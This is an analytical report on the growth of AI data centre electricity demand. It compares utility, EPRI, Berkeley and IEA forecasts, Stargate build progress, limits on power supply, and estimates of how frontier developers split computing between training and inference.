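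The scenarios imply that electricity use in all US data centres will grow 1.13x to 1.27x a year. AI's consumption would grow faster. EPRI estimates that AI accounts for 15% to 25% of data centre electricity. If it used 20% in 2024 and other uses stay constant, AI's consumption would grow 1.36x a year in the low scenario and 1.61x in the high one. If other uses grow too, AI's consumption would have to grow more slowly for the total to stay the same.

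The low scenario already looks too cautious, because it adds only 12 to 21 GW to the 2024 capacity in six years. *AI data center build advances at full speed* (Arnold, 2026) reports that the research firm BloombergNEF estimated over 23 GW was under construction worldwide at the end of September 2025, with about three quarters of it, or 17 GW, in the United States. That 17 GW would cover nearly all the growth in the low scenario, without counting anything that opened earlier in 2025 or started construction later.

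### Why requests for grid power overstate demand

Utilities' forecasts have risen even faster than EPRI's. In three years, their combined forecast for five-year growth in US peak demand rose from 24 GW to 166 GW, according to Grid Strategies' *National Load Growth Report 2025* (2025). Data centres account for about 55% of that growth, or 91 GW.

Duplicate applications inflate such totals. A developer that wants to build one 500 MW data centre may apply to three utilities because it doesn't know which can connect it soonest, then build wherever it gets the best answer. The three utilities together record 1,500 MW of requests. Each may forecast its own territory reasonably, but adding the forecasts counts the same data centre more than once.

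Other applications come from developers who have no tenant, chips or financing yet. A place in the queue costs little compared with a data centre, and a grid connection makes land more valuable. T&D World's *U.S. Data Center Development Faces New Challenges Amid Slowing Growth* reports the consultancy Wood Mackenzie's estimate that newer entrants lead 39% of planned US capacity, much of it in large speculative projects.

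Even a project that goes ahead takes years to reach its requested power. EPRI says that peak demand is typically well below a data centre's stated maximum, and that announced capacity should be treated as a "pipeline indicator". The Abilene site requires about 1.2 GW for eight buildings, but only one was running in September 2025. A utility that had counted the whole site from its opening date would have overestimated its demand eightfold.

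There is disagreement about how many projects will be late. In March 2026, Sightline Climate (2026), a market research firm, was tracking 190 GW of large data centres announced since 2024. At least 16 GW was due to open in 2026, but the firm found only 5 GW under construction, and building usually takes 12 to 18 months. It also found that 26% of the capacity due in 2025 had been delayed. According to Latitude Media's *Up to half of the world's data centers may be delayed* (2026), the firm expected 30% to 50% of the large data centres due in 2026 to be late, and a quarter of the projects hadn't disclosed how they would get power.

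SemiAnalysis, a chip and data centre research firm, called the 5 GW figure far too low, because satellite images showed the two largest hyperscalers alone building more than that. Epoch AI's data support this objection. The sites it tracks added about 6 GW of total power between March and September 2026, and builders must have started nearly all of it before March. Sightline's evidence of past delays is more convincing than its count of current construction.

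### Stargate's plans and progress

Stargate is a $500 billion programme by OpenAI, Oracle and the investment company SoftBank. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) lists seven US sites with over 9 GW of planned capacity, which the companies aim to complete by 2029.

| Site | Planned total power (GW) | Construction began | Expected completion | Main power source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 | Q2 2024 | Q4 2026 | On-site gas and grid |
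| Shackelford County, Texas | 2.0 | Q3 2025 | Q4 2028 | On-site gas |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 2.2 | Q4 2025 | Q4 2028 | On-site gas |
| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 | Q3 2025 | Q4 2028 | On-site, type unknown |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 | Q1 2026 | Q4 2028 | Grid |
| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 | Q4 2025 | Q4 2028 | Grid |
| Lordstown, Ohio | Under 0.3 | Q4 2025 | Unknown | Grid |

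In April 2026 only 0.3 GW was operating, all of it at Abilene. Epoch AI first published an estimate of 0.6 GW because four of the eight buildings appeared complete in satellite images. It halved the estimate after Oracle posted that 200 MW was operational, which matches the IT power of two buildings.

In September, Oracle said it had delivered six buildings at Abilene with 618 MW of IT power, or about 0.9 GW of total power. It gave no date for the remaining two. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates that they began operating around 1 November, based on how long an earlier building took. That would bring the site to its planned 1.2 GW and mean that it passed 1 GW about four months later than Epoch AI had forecast a year earlier.

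Abilene provides about an eighth of the planned total. The other sites were not operating in April, but developers expected to hand over the first buildings in Milam County by October and in Shackelford County late in 2026. Handover comes before the data centre is fully operational.

Completing the remaining 8 GW by the end of 2028 requires adding about a third of a gigawatt every month. Abilene added 1 GW in the 13 months after its first building opened, so the other sites together must add capacity about four times as fast. They can be built in parallel, and five of the six are at least as large as Abilene. But Abilene took 29 months from land clearing to its estimated completion. At the same pace, the New Mexico site would have about 1.5 GW after three years, instead of the 2.2 GW in its schedule.

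Plans can also change without reducing total demand. OpenAI planned to expand Abilene to 2.1 GW but decided to put the extra capacity elsewhere. Microsoft then took over the adjacent 900 MW site. Someone who subtracted OpenAI's cancelled expansion from a national forecast would have failed to count Microsoft's use of the site.

### Whether power supply will slow growth

Many analysts have expected electricity to limit AI before chips or money do. In 2024, the think tank IFP wrote that the world's AI power demand could grow by over 130 GW by 2030, while US generation was forecast to grow by only 30 GW. In 2026, RAND estimated that the United States could add about 82 GW of net new capacity by 2030.

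By a rough calculation, a limit of 82 GW on new US generation would hold growth in the world's AI capacity below the 1.5x to 1.6x a year implied by capital spending that rises 40% a year. The calculation assumes that the United States had half of the world's 32 GW of AI capacity at the end of 2025 and keeps that share, and that each new gigawatt of AI capacity needs a gigawatt of generation. If AI got all of the new supply, US capacity would reach 98 GW by the end of 2030 and the world total would reach 196 GW, which is growth of 1.44x a year. If data centres got only 55% of the new supply, in line with their share of utilities' growth forecasts, growth would be about 1.3x a year.

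RAND treats its estimates as open to change. In *What Is Blocking U.S. Power Expansion for AI*, it argues that faster permits and grid connections, supplemental generation, and fuller use of transmission lines could substantially increase supply. But in *Accelerating Large-Scale Grid Infrastructure Projects to Win the AI Race*, Arciniegas Rueda, Bain and colleagues (2025) consider existing assets the most practical near-term source of power, because permits, regulation and supply chains constrain new construction before 2030.

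Equipment is a large part of the problem. NYU DRI's *Power Is the First AI Policy* reports that buyers wait four to five years for transformers, up from 24 to 30 months before the AI boom. It also reports that the utility AEP Ohio has stopped accepting new data centre connections.

Epoch AI argued in December 2025 that power is less of a bottleneck than most people think, because electricity is cheap relative to chips and AI companies can therefore afford power that other customers would consider too expensive. Epoch AI's cost model supports the premise. A gigawatt of computing equipment costs about $8.5 billion a year to own and run. At 70% utilisation, the site would use about 7 TWh a year, which costs $560 million at an assumed price of $80 per megawatt-hour. Doubling the electricity price would add less than 7% to the annual cost. Leaving the equipment idle for one month would waste around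 $650 million.

Companies can therefore pay extra to avoid waiting for the grid, most commonly by generating power from gas on site. *Data centers’ share of US electricity seen doubling by 2030* (Marshall, 2026) cites a study by the research firm Cleanview, which found that a third of planned US data centres would generate their own power, mostly from gas. Uptime Institute's *Giant data centers* (2026) found that the largest data centres proposed in the first half of 2026 were planned to run entirely without the grid.

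Solar power with batteries would also be affordable. Where panels average 20% of their rated output, supplying a steady 1 GW takes 5 GW of panels and perhaps 18 GWh of batteries to last the night. At an assumed $1 per watt for installed panels and $200 per kilowatt-hour for batteries, this would cost $8.6 billion, about a fifth of the data centre's price. Several cloudy days in a row would still require backup power.

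A data centre that can cut its power use in the few hours of highest demand can rely more on existing power stations and needs less new generation. It can do this by postponing some work, moving it to another region or switching to batteries. *Powering Data Centers* (Wilson, 2026) lists field demonstrations of these methods in Phoenix, Chicago, London and elsewhere. The demonstrations are evidence that the methods work at individual sites, but they don't show how many gigawatts the methods could free. EPRI's 2026 scenarios include no benefit from flexibility.

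Epoch AI's argument is stronger if higher prices lead manufacturers to produce more equipment, rather than only changing who gets it. One rich company can outbid a factory or a utility for a gas turbine, but AI companies can't all do this at once unless manufacturers produce more turbines. On-site plants also need electrical equipment, and RAND's *Supply Chain, Energy, and AI Nexus* (2026) warns that shortages could hold back grid connections, on-site plants and off-grid projects. The argument is therefore more convincing for a single project than for 100 GW of projects.

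So far, power seems to have delayed data centres more than it has limited the number of chips in use. TSMC's managers saw wafers as the tighter constraint, and Microsoft has been putting delivered chips to use faster than before. Chips and memory will probably remain at least as limiting as power through 2027. After that, power could hold US growth down towards 1.4x or 1.5x a year if spending keeps rising by 40% or more.

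A shortage in the United States wouldn't slow world growth by the same amount, because companies can build elsewhere. North America's share of newly proposed power at giant data centres fell from 80% in 2025 to 64% in the first half of 2026, according to Uptime Institute.

This is why demand wanted and demand served need separate forecasts. Demand wanted is the power that companies would use if they could get it on acceptable terms. Anthropic's 2025 forecast that the US AI sector would need at least 50 GW by 2028 describes demand wanted, as does RAND's projection of up to 327 GW worldwide by 2030. Demand served is the power that working data centres can draw, which depends on whichever of chips, buildings and electricity is scarcest. If spending grows 40% a year, companies would want roughly 125 to 160 GW in the United States by the end of 2030. If RAND's 82 GW is the most the country can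 add, 30 to 60 GW of that would have to move abroad, wait or find power that RAND didn't count.

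## What energy-system models project

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory forecasts the yearly electricity use of data centres in the United States, and the IEA does the same for the world. Both expect AI's electricity use to grow more slowly than the 1.5x to 2x a year that chip sales, factory capacity and spending suggest.

### From server shipments to electricity use

Shehabi, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, produced the Berkeley estimate at the request of Congress. They start by counting equipment. For servers, the calculation is:

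annual electricity use = servers in service × average power per server × 8,760 hours × PUE

The number of servers in service is estimated by adding up shipments over the lifetime of a server, which is put at 5.7 years by 2023. Past and forecast shipment figures come from market research firms, mainly IDC. The PUE comes from simulations of cooling systems in local weather.

Average power depends on how much of the time a server is busy:

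average power = (busy power × share of time busy) + (idle power × share of time idle)

The researchers estimate from tests on servers with eight H100s that heavy training draws about 78% of rated power. They use 70% because commercial servers also run lighter work. An idle server drew about 18%, which they round to 20%.

The share of time a server is busy is much less certain. Shehabi and colleagues assumed 80% for training and 40% for inference, based on conversations with industry experts. Smith, Hubbard and colleagues cut the inference figure to 20% by 2030 in a June 2026 update, *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, after experts told them that operators install enough servers for the busiest hours, which leaves many idle the rest of the time. Some experts also thought that idle servers might draw up to half of their rated power, because operators keep them ready to respond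 quickly. The update therefore includes a scenario with higher figures for both.

The last column below applies the formula to these assumptions.

| Work | Share of time busy | Busy power (% of rating) | Idle power (% of rating) | Average power (% of rating) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 80% | 70% | 20% | 60% |
| Inference, 2024 report | 40% | 70% | 20% | 40% |
| Inference, 2026 update | 20% | 70% | 20% | 30% |
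| Inference, high scenario | 30% | 70% | 30% | 42% |

Smith and colleagues expect inference to account for about 80% of AI servers' power in 2030. With that mix, the average AI server would draw 36% of its rated power, or 46% in the high scenario. EPRI assumed 70% of rated power and de Vries-Gao assumed 65%, so for the same chips they would estimate almost twice as much electricity use as the 36% figure implies.

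The 20% figure is probably too low while chips are scarce. A company that can't get enough chips has a strong reason to fill quiet hours with training or other work that can wait. IEA (2026) also notes that AI agents can keep working when no user is waiting for an answer. An average of 40% to 70% of rated power seems more likely for the next few years, but there is little measured data to test this estimate.

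According to Mytton's *AI data center energy in 2026*, the IEA extended Berkeley's method to the whole world. The IEA's main input is also the industry's near-term forecast of server shipments.

### The results

Berkeley's 2024 report projected that US data centres would use between 325 and 580 TWh in 2028. The range is wide partly because IDC had sharply raised its forecast of chip shipments within a year, and the report used the old forecast for the low end and the new one for the high end.

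In April 2025, the IEA projected that data centres worldwide would use 945 TWh in 2030, with demand growing about 15% a year overall and 30% a year for servers with AI chips. Its 2026 revision raised the total only slightly, to 950 TWh, of which AI-focused data centres would use 465 TWh. *Key questions on energy and AI* (Kauf, 2026), an IEA presentation, projects that demand from conventional data centres will grow 40% between 2025 and 2030. These figures imply that AI-focused data centres used roughly 140 to 155 TWh in 2025.

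| Projection | Coverage | Starting level (TWh) | Projected level (TWh) | Annual growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shehabi and colleagues, December 2024 | All US data centres | 176 in 2023 | 325–580 in 2028 | 13–27% |
| IEA, April 2025 | All data centres worldwide | 415 in 2024 | 945 in 2030 | 15% |
| IEA, 2026 | All data centres worldwide | 485 in 2025 | 950 in 2030 | 14% |
| IEA, 2026 | AI-focused data centres worldwide | 140–155 in 2025 | 465 in 2030 | 25–27% |
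| Smith and colleagues, June 2026 | All US data centres | 192 in 2024 | 649 in 2030 (range 521–843) | 22% |

Berkeley's new US figure for 2030 is about 50% higher than the IEA's, which Mytton gives as 426 TWh. Smith and colleagues attribute the gap to different assumptions about server shipments. Part of the gap may only reflect where chips are placed, because they assume that every custom AI chip, such as Google's TPUs, goes to the United States. If the whole gap were extra AI demand, the IEA's figure for AI-focused data centres in 2030 would rise from 465 to nearly 690 TWh, and the growth in their electricity use would rise to about 1.35x a year.

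Berkeley's projection for AI alone is closer to the usual range. AI servers would use 55% of the 649 TWh, or about 357 TWh before cooling. They used an estimated 40 TWh or slightly more in 2023, according to the 2024 report. If they used about 45 TWh in 2024, their use would grow 1.4x a year to 2030.

The same method gives much faster growth for the past. Shehabi and colleagues estimate that US AI servers used less than 2 TWh in 2017, so their consumption grew at least 1.65x a year up to 2023. The low projected growth rates therefore come from the forecasts fed into the models, not from the method.

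### Why 30% is so far below 50% to 100%

The choice of starting year makes the IEA and other forecasters seem to disagree more than they do. The IEA's 30% annual growth rate is an average for 2024 to 2030, and it found that AI-focused data centres grew 50% in the first of those years. A 50% rise followed by a tripling over the next five years averages 28% a year over the six years. The IEA accepts that recent growth was fast, but expects the rate to fall by about half immediately.

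The starting year also explains why the 2026 edition's forecast looks lower than the 2025 edition's. The 2025 edition projected that electricity use by AI-optimised data centres would more than quadruple from 2024 to 2030, according to PV Tech's *AI data centre demand to ‘more than double’ by 2030*. The 2026 edition projects that it will triple from 2025 to 2030, which would bring it to about 4.5 times the 2024 level.

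Most of the remaining gap comes from slower growth in chip shipments. The IEA expects annual AI chip shipments to grow 2.2x from 2025 to 2030, or 1.17x a year. Smith and colleagues project that US shipments will rise from 7 million in 2024 to 19 million in 2030, or 1.18x a year, with little change in the power of each server after 2026. By contrast, the total rated power of AI chips sold worldwide grew 1.9x in 2025.

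Total capacity was 32 GW at the end of 2025, with 19 GW added that year. If annual additions grow 1.17x a year, total capacity will reach 188 GW by the end of 2030, an average growth of 1.42x a year. If chips last only five years, as Smith and colleagues assume, everything installed by the end of 2025 will have left service by then, and average growth falls to 1.37x a year.

This is still above the IEA's 25% to 27%. A larger starting base could explain some of the difference, because the same additions would then be a smaller percentage of the total. The base would be larger because AI-focused data centres also contain ordinary servers, and because the sales count leaves out AI chips sold before 2022.

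Falling utilisation explains very little of the gap. In Berkeley's update, the shift towards inference lowers the average AI server's draw from about 40% of its rated power in 2024 to 36% in 2030. This reduces annual growth by less than two percentage points.

Efficiency gains have a limited effect in both models because the models start from physical servers. A chip that does twice as much computing with the same power counts for just as much electricity, so better chips lower the projection only if companies buy fewer of them. Better cooling lowers the projection directly, but Berkeley expects the average US PUE to fall only from 1.45 to 1.36 by 2030, which takes about one percentage point off annual growth.

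The IEA attributes the slow growth it projects in shipments mainly to supply limits. It cites long waits for grid connections and equipment, and analysts' estimates that current production of high-bandwidth memory can support at most about 25 GW of AI servers a year through 2027. It expects additions of around 20 GW a year by 2030.

These figures leave out cooling and some other equipment. By Epoch AI's ratios for the GB200, 20 GW of servers corresponds to about 32 GW of data centre capacity, and the memory limit corresponds to about 40 GW. Capital spending implies additions of about 30 GW in 2026, so the IEA's projection holds only if annual additions almost stop growing after that year. A financing crisis could cause that, but Amazon and Alphabet plan to spend considerably more in 2027, so the projection looks too low for at least the next two years.

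### How much of the gap is only units

Part of the apparent disagreement between projections disappears when figures in GW are converted to TWh. If annual additions of AI capacity grow by a factor of 1.3 each year from their 2025 level, total capacity reaches 255 GW at the end of 2030. The table below converts this to electricity use, assuming 70% utilisation.

| Step | Capacity or average draw (GW) | Electricity over the year (TWh) |
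|---|---|---|
| Year-end capacity, running at full power all year | 255 | 2,230 |
| Average capacity during 2030, at full power | 220 | 1,930 |
| Average capacity at 70% utilisation | 154 | 1,350 |
| IEA projection for AI-focused data centres | 53 | 465 |

The first and last rows differ by nearly 1,800 TWh. Half of this gap comes from using the year-end figure and ignoring utilisation. The other half comes from disagreement about how much AI capacity there will be. At 40% utilisation, the third row would be 770 TWh, and those two choices would account for more than four fifths of the gap.

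Utilisation also determines how soon AI could use the 465 TWh a year that the IEA projects. At 70% utilisation, using that much in a year takes an average of 76 GW of capacity. If companies add 30 GW in 2026 and again in 2027, the capacity they own will average 76 GW during 2027, though installation delays would push the date to about 2028. At 40% utilisation, with the same annual additions, AI would reach 465 TWh in 2029 or 2030, close to the IEA's date.

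The IEA's estimate of 140 to 155 TWh for 2025 fits the higher utilisation better. The AI chips sold by then accounted for an average of about 22 GW of data centre capacity during the year, and the estimate is 73% to 80% of what they would use at full power. True utilisation was probably lower, because some of that electricity went to other equipment in the same buildings.

Converting TWh back into GW is also difficult because the result depends on the assumed utilisation. Smith and colleagues convert 649 TWh into 148 GW by assuming 50% utilisation, but the 148 GW refers to the grid connections that data centres request, which include spare capacity. At 70%, the same electricity use would correspond to 106 GW. In their scenario with busier inference servers, US data centres use 20% more electricity without needing any more capacity.

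### The record of past forecasts

Past forecasts of data centre electricity use show the risk of extending a steep trend. US data centres roughly doubled their electricity use between 2000 and 2005, but it stayed near 60 TWh a year from about 2010 to 2016, even though the industry expanded greatly.

Shehabi and colleagues attribute this mainly to companies moving work from their own server rooms to large shared data centres. In 2014, servers in small and in-house data centres averaged 11% utilisation, compared with 45% at the largest cloud companies, so the cloud companies needed far fewer machines for the same work. In-house data centres' share of server electricity fell from over 60% in 2014 to about 10% in 2023. Cooling also improved, and idle servers drew less power.

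Forecasters often missed such changes. The Center on Global Energy Policy's *Projecting the Electricity Demand Growth of Generative AI Large Language Models* mentions the argument that analysts have often overestimated data centre electricity use. Mytton reviewed 258 estimates published between 2007 and 2021 and found only two reliable sources. Many of the weaker forecasts applied a constant growth rate to an estimate for one year, which compounds any error.

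Berkeley's own 2016 report shows how extending a modest growth rate over many years can produce a large error. For the largest servers, it extended an earlier trend of 7% annual growth in power from 2007 to 2020, which gave 20 kilowatts per server. The most powerful servers on the market draw about half that, or 10 kilowatts.

The same report also made projections that proved too low. Its main scenario kept total electricity use flat until 2020, but AI servers began to add noticeably to demand in 2017. Berkeley now estimates that actual use in 2018 to 2020 was higher than in any of the report's scenarios. In 2021, the US Energy Information Administration projected that US data centres would use 88 TWh in 2030, according to the Center on Global Energy Policy. Berkeley estimates that they used twice that much in 2023.

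Forecasters overestimated demand when they assumed that fast growth would continue into the 2010s, then underestimated it when they expected demand to stay flat during the AI boom. Because they have erred in both directions, their record doesn't show that current forecasts are too high.

Forecasts for the next few years have been more accurate. The IEA found that worldwide growth in 2025 matched its projection. Berkeley's updated reference case puts US use in 2028 at 464 TWh, near the middle of its earlier range. In *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, a talk on the Berkeley findings, Smith (2025) explains that forecasters can base three- to four-year projections on chip orders and construction, but that longer ones are much more speculative. Even shipment forecasts are unstable. By late 2025, analysts had cut some estimates of the number of AI chips shipped in 2030 by as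 much as half, while raising their revenue forecasts, because they expected fewer but more powerful chips.

### Whether efficiency will slow growth again

Mytton argues that the biggest efficiency gains of the 2010s are no longer available to AI. Companies could move ordinary computing out of inefficient server rooms only once, and the major AI developers started in modern data centres. Berkeley's figures support this for cooling. US facilities that serve AI equipment have an estimated average PUE of 1.145, so eliminating all cooling and power losses would save just 13% of their electricity. By comparison, lowering PUE from the 2014 average of 1.6 to 1.145 saves 28%.

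Chips and software have much more room to improve. Performance per watt is still rising with each generation of chips, although the IEA says progress is slowing. Software has improved faster. Google reported that the energy used by a typical text prompt fell 33-fold in the year to May 2025. Mytton is sceptical of the highest forecasts because companies have a strong financial incentive to keep finding such savings.

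Whether these gains reduce total electricity use depends on how much AI use grows in response:

total electricity = number of tasks × electricity per task

If electricity use per task falls by 90%, total electricity use still rises when people run more than ten times as many tasks. The efficiency gain can itself cause this rise by making AI cheaper, which encourages more use, an effect known as the Jevons paradox. Users can also move to more demanding tasks. The IEA estimates that an agent working through several steps with a reasoning model can use about 50 watt-hours, roughly a thousand times as much as a simple text answer from a medium-sized model.

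So far, growth in AI use has outweighed the savings from efficiency. The IEA says electricity per AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year recently, yet AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025. If all of that electricity had gone to comparable tasks, AI would have done at least 15 times as much work as the year before. These figures don't prove that efficiency caused the growth in use, since better models would have attracted users anyway.

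Efficiency is unlikely to reduce electricity use while customers want more computing than companies can supply. A developer that halves the computing needed for each answer can use the freed chips to serve more customers or train another model, and those chips will draw about as much power as before. Once supply catches up, the savings could slow growth if companies then need fewer new chips. In the IEA's High Efficiency Case, stronger progress in chips, software and buildings lowers data centre electricity use in 2035 by just over 15%, with the same demand for AI and digital services. Spread over ten years, that reduces annual growth by less than two percentage points.

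## What the power is used for

At the end of 2025, the five frontier developers with the most computing capacity used a little over a third of the AI computing power in operation worldwide. Of these, only OpenAI and Anthropic have a known breakdown of computing spending by type of work. OpenAI spent about half of its 2025 computing budget on research and training, Anthropic spent about 60%, and both spent the rest on inference.

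### Five frontier developers

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the computing power each developer uses, whoever owns the chips. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their computing power from cloud companies. Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs, the frontier AI divisions of Google and Meta, get only part of the computing power their parent companies own.

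| Developer | Computing power, end of 2025 (million H100-equivalents) | 90% interval | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Power capacity the company disclosed |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Google's chips and a partly guessed share |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | A competitor's estimate of its power capacity |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Meta's chips and a mostly guessed share |
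| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | Its data centres in Memphis |

The OpenAI figure is among the most reliable. The company disclosed 1.9 GW of capacity, about three times as much as a year earlier, and Epoch AI converts this to chips by assuming that OpenAI's purchases matched the mix Nvidia was selling. The main uncertainty is whether 1.9 GW covers only computing equipment, which Epoch AI considers 90% likely, or whole buildings, which would mean fewer chips. A separate estimate based on OpenAI's reported $16.3 billion of cloud spending in 2025 gives 1.64 million H100-equivalents, close to the main estimate. Neither estimate is likely to include the chips Microsoft uses to sell OpenAI's models to its own customers, which could add as much as 25%.

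The estimate for Anthropic starts from 1.4 GW, a figure in a memo that OpenAI wrote for its investors. OpenAI had an interest in making a competitor look small, and the memo is hard to reconcile with spending. It puts Anthropic's capacity at about three quarters of OpenAI's, but Anthropic's cloud bill was only 42% as large. Cheaper chips or rapid growth late in the year could explain the difference. Physical evidence also supports a total above 1 million. Amazon's campus in Indiana, built for Anthropic, held about 700,000 Trainium2 chips, or 470,000 H100-equivalents, and Anthropic rents many Nvidia and Google chips elsewhere.

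The DeepMind estimate involves more guesswork. Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI assumes 69% of them were running. Google says that around half of its machine-learning computing goes to its cloud division. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's models use 35% of that half and 57% of the other half, or 46% overall, but the true share could be anywhere from a third to two thirds.

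Meta publishes even less about how it allocates its AI chips. Analysts estimate that roughly half of them serve its frontier lab, and Epoch AI describes its own range for that share as "vibe-sy".

### How installation delays change the shares

Turning these estimates into shares of the world total requires an assumption about how many of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were running. If chips start running one quarter after sale, the number is about 16 million, according to Epoch AI, and if they take two quarters, it is about 12 million.

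| Developer | Share if every chip sold was running | Share with a one-quarter delay | Share with a two-quarter delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 9% | 11% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 8% | 10% | 13% |
| Anthropic | 6% | 7% | 10% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 5% | 6% | 8% |
| SpaceXAI | 3% | 4% | 5% |
| All five | 31% | 38% | 51% |

The 51% share is too high because a longer delay also reduces the developers' own figures. Epoch AI calculates DeepMind's and Meta's computing power from the chips their parent companies own, and fewer of those chips would be running. Adjusting these two estimates for a two-quarter delay lowers the combined share to about 47%. OpenAI's estimate would also fall, since its 1.9 GW would contain fewer newer, more efficient chips.

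The actual delay is uncertain. CoreWeave said in May 2025 that its hardware took about three months to install, and by late 2025 installation took only weeks. But Nvidia may record a sale before a cloud company receives the chips, for instance when it sells them to a server manufacturer. A delay of about one quarter therefore seems reasonable. With that delay, the five developers would have used half of the world's capacity only if their combined total was 30% above the central estimates.

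Shares of electrical power are similar. The chips sold by September 2025 need roughly 18 GW for computing equipment alone. OpenAI's 1.9 GW is 10% of that, and Anthropic's 1.4 GW is 8%.

### Who uses the rest

With a one-quarter delay, about 10 million H100-equivalents were running for other users. Some of these served Google's and Meta's older businesses. Subtracting the labs' shares and Google's cloud division from the two companies' running chips leaves about 1.6 million H100-equivalents, or 10% of the world total. Many of these probably run recommender systems. Meta's recommender systems are large transformers, the same design chatbots use, and the company credits them with much of a 30% rise in time spent on Instagram videos. Advertising brings Meta over $200 billion a year, so even a small improvement can pay for a lot of chips.

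Google's cloud customers used roughly another 1.1 million, though some of those chips were rented to Anthropic and are also counted in Anthropic's total. These estimates leave at least 7 million H100-equivalents, nearly half of the world's running capacity, unassigned to any user.

The likely users include:

- **Microsoft and Amazon**, which develop models of their own. The computing power they use for this is unknown.
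- **Chinese companies.** About 10% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in China, according to Epoch AI.
- **Smaller language model developers.** Individually, these use little. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai) combined, Epoch AI found.
- **Companies that run open-weight models**, which anyone can download and use on rented chips.
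- **Developers of image, video, biology and robotics models.**

The two leading developers' share of AI power is probably rising. Outside forecasts cited by Epoch AI in May 2026 put OpenAI and Anthropic at 5 to 6 GW each by the end of 2026. If those figures are for computing equipment and about 55 GW of data centre capacity is running worldwide by then, the two companies would use 25% to 30% of the total, up from 18% a year earlier. Some of their growth comes from taking over existing capacity, which doesn't add to total demand. For example, Anthropic agreed in 2026 to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents.

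### Research, training and inference

A developer's research and development includes much more than training the models it releases, such as running small experiments, generating artificial training data and training models that never reach the public. OpenAI spent about $5 billion of its $6.8 billion computing budget on research and development in 2024, or roughly three quarters, and about half of a much larger budget in 2025. According to press reports cited by Epoch AI, Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training in 2025, which is 60% of its reported $6.8 billion cloud bill. These figures come from reported company finances, and the two companies together used less than a fifth of the world's AI computing power, so the figures can't establish the worldwide split between research and development and other uses.

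Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated how much of the research budget goes to the final training runs of released models. MiniMax and Z.ai had disclosed their research computing costs when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Denain and Wu estimated the number of operations used to train each released model, then converted it to a cost:

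cost of a training run = operations ÷ (operations per chip-hour at full speed × share of full speed achieved) × price per chip-hour

Final training runs made up 22.6% of research computing costs at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. An earlier estimate of OpenAI's share in 2024 was 9.6%. The MiniMax figure is the least certain because it depends heavily on one video model whose training could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without the company's video models, its share would be about 12%.

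These are shares of spending. Shares of computation could differ, because final runs keep chips busy while experiments involve failed jobs, debugging and waiting. Spending is the more useful measure for power capacity, since a rented chip needs a power connection even when it is idle between experiments.

If final runs still took about 10% of OpenAI's research budget in 2025, they used about 5% of its computing over the year. Their share could have been much higher for short periods. For example, a run that occupied 20% of the company's chips for three months would average 5% over a year.

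Spending on research computing can grow even when final training runs shrink. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less computation than GPT-4.5, yet its projected total for this spending rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI.

Older figures give inference a larger share. EPRI cites a 2022 paper in which Google reported that 60% of its machine-learning energy over three years went to inference and 40% to training. Facebook reported the same year that 10% of its AI power capacity went to experiments, 20% to training and 70% to inference. Both splits predate ChatGPT and the large training budgets that followed, so they are only of historical interest.

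### Erdil's argument for similar shares

Ege Erdil's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*, published by Epoch AI, gives a theoretical reason to expect training and inference to stay similar in size. Developers can often reach the same performance either by training a small model for longer, which reduces the compute needed for each answer, or by training less and having the model do more work per answer, for instance by reasoning in steps or making several attempts.

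Suppose a developer uses 1 unit of computation for training and 100 for inference. If ten times as much training gives the same quality with a tenth of the inference, the developer can switch to 10 units of each, reducing the total from 101 to 20. The same reasoning applies in reverse when training uses more computation than inference, so total computation is lowest when the two are equal.

The exchange rate need not be one to one. If increasing training by a factor of 10^β reduces the inference needed by a factor of 10^α, then the total cost is lowest when

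training ÷ inference = α ÷ β

For example, if ten times as much training computation cuts inference computation a hundredfold, then α is 2, β is 1, and training should get two thirds of the total. Inference should get ten times as much computation as training only if a tenfold increase in training cuts inference by just 20% or so. Erdil considered that implausible, because a review of known techniques by Villalobos and Atkinson had found that each could typically cut either training or inference computation about tenfold by increasing the other somewhat more than tenfold.

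The argument fails if developers have already used up these techniques. It also assumes that developers can predict before training a model how much customers will use it.

OpenAI's even split between training and inference in 2025 is weak evidence for Erdil's mechanism, because it seems to confirm his prediction only if "training" includes all research. The techniques in the review mostly concern how a developer trains and runs a particular model, and final training runs use much less computing than inference. In 2024 OpenAI spent about $500 million on final runs, while EPRI cites a projection of $2 billion for inference, four times as much. If final runs took 10% of research computing in 2025, inference used about ten times as much computing as final runs that year. Experiments can also reduce the computing needed for inference by finding better designs, but the review didn't measure by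 how much.

### Reasoning models and agents in 2026

Reasoning models and agents do far more computation per request than earlier chatbots, which could raise the share of power used for inference. *AI's compute wars* (Axios, 2026) reported that even record spending wasn't buying enough computing power to meet demand in April.

Some of this extra work is for training rather than for customers. Developers train reasoning models partly by having them attempt many problems and rewarding good answers, so training now includes a lot of inference. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) distinguishes inference for outside users from inference that is part of training inside the lab. A chip may do nearly the same work in both cases, but companies would record the first as inference and the second as research in their accounts.

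Anthropic's finances are the best evidence of what happened in 2026. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter. According to the research firm Sacra, revenue was 1.72 times that expense, or about $17 billion.

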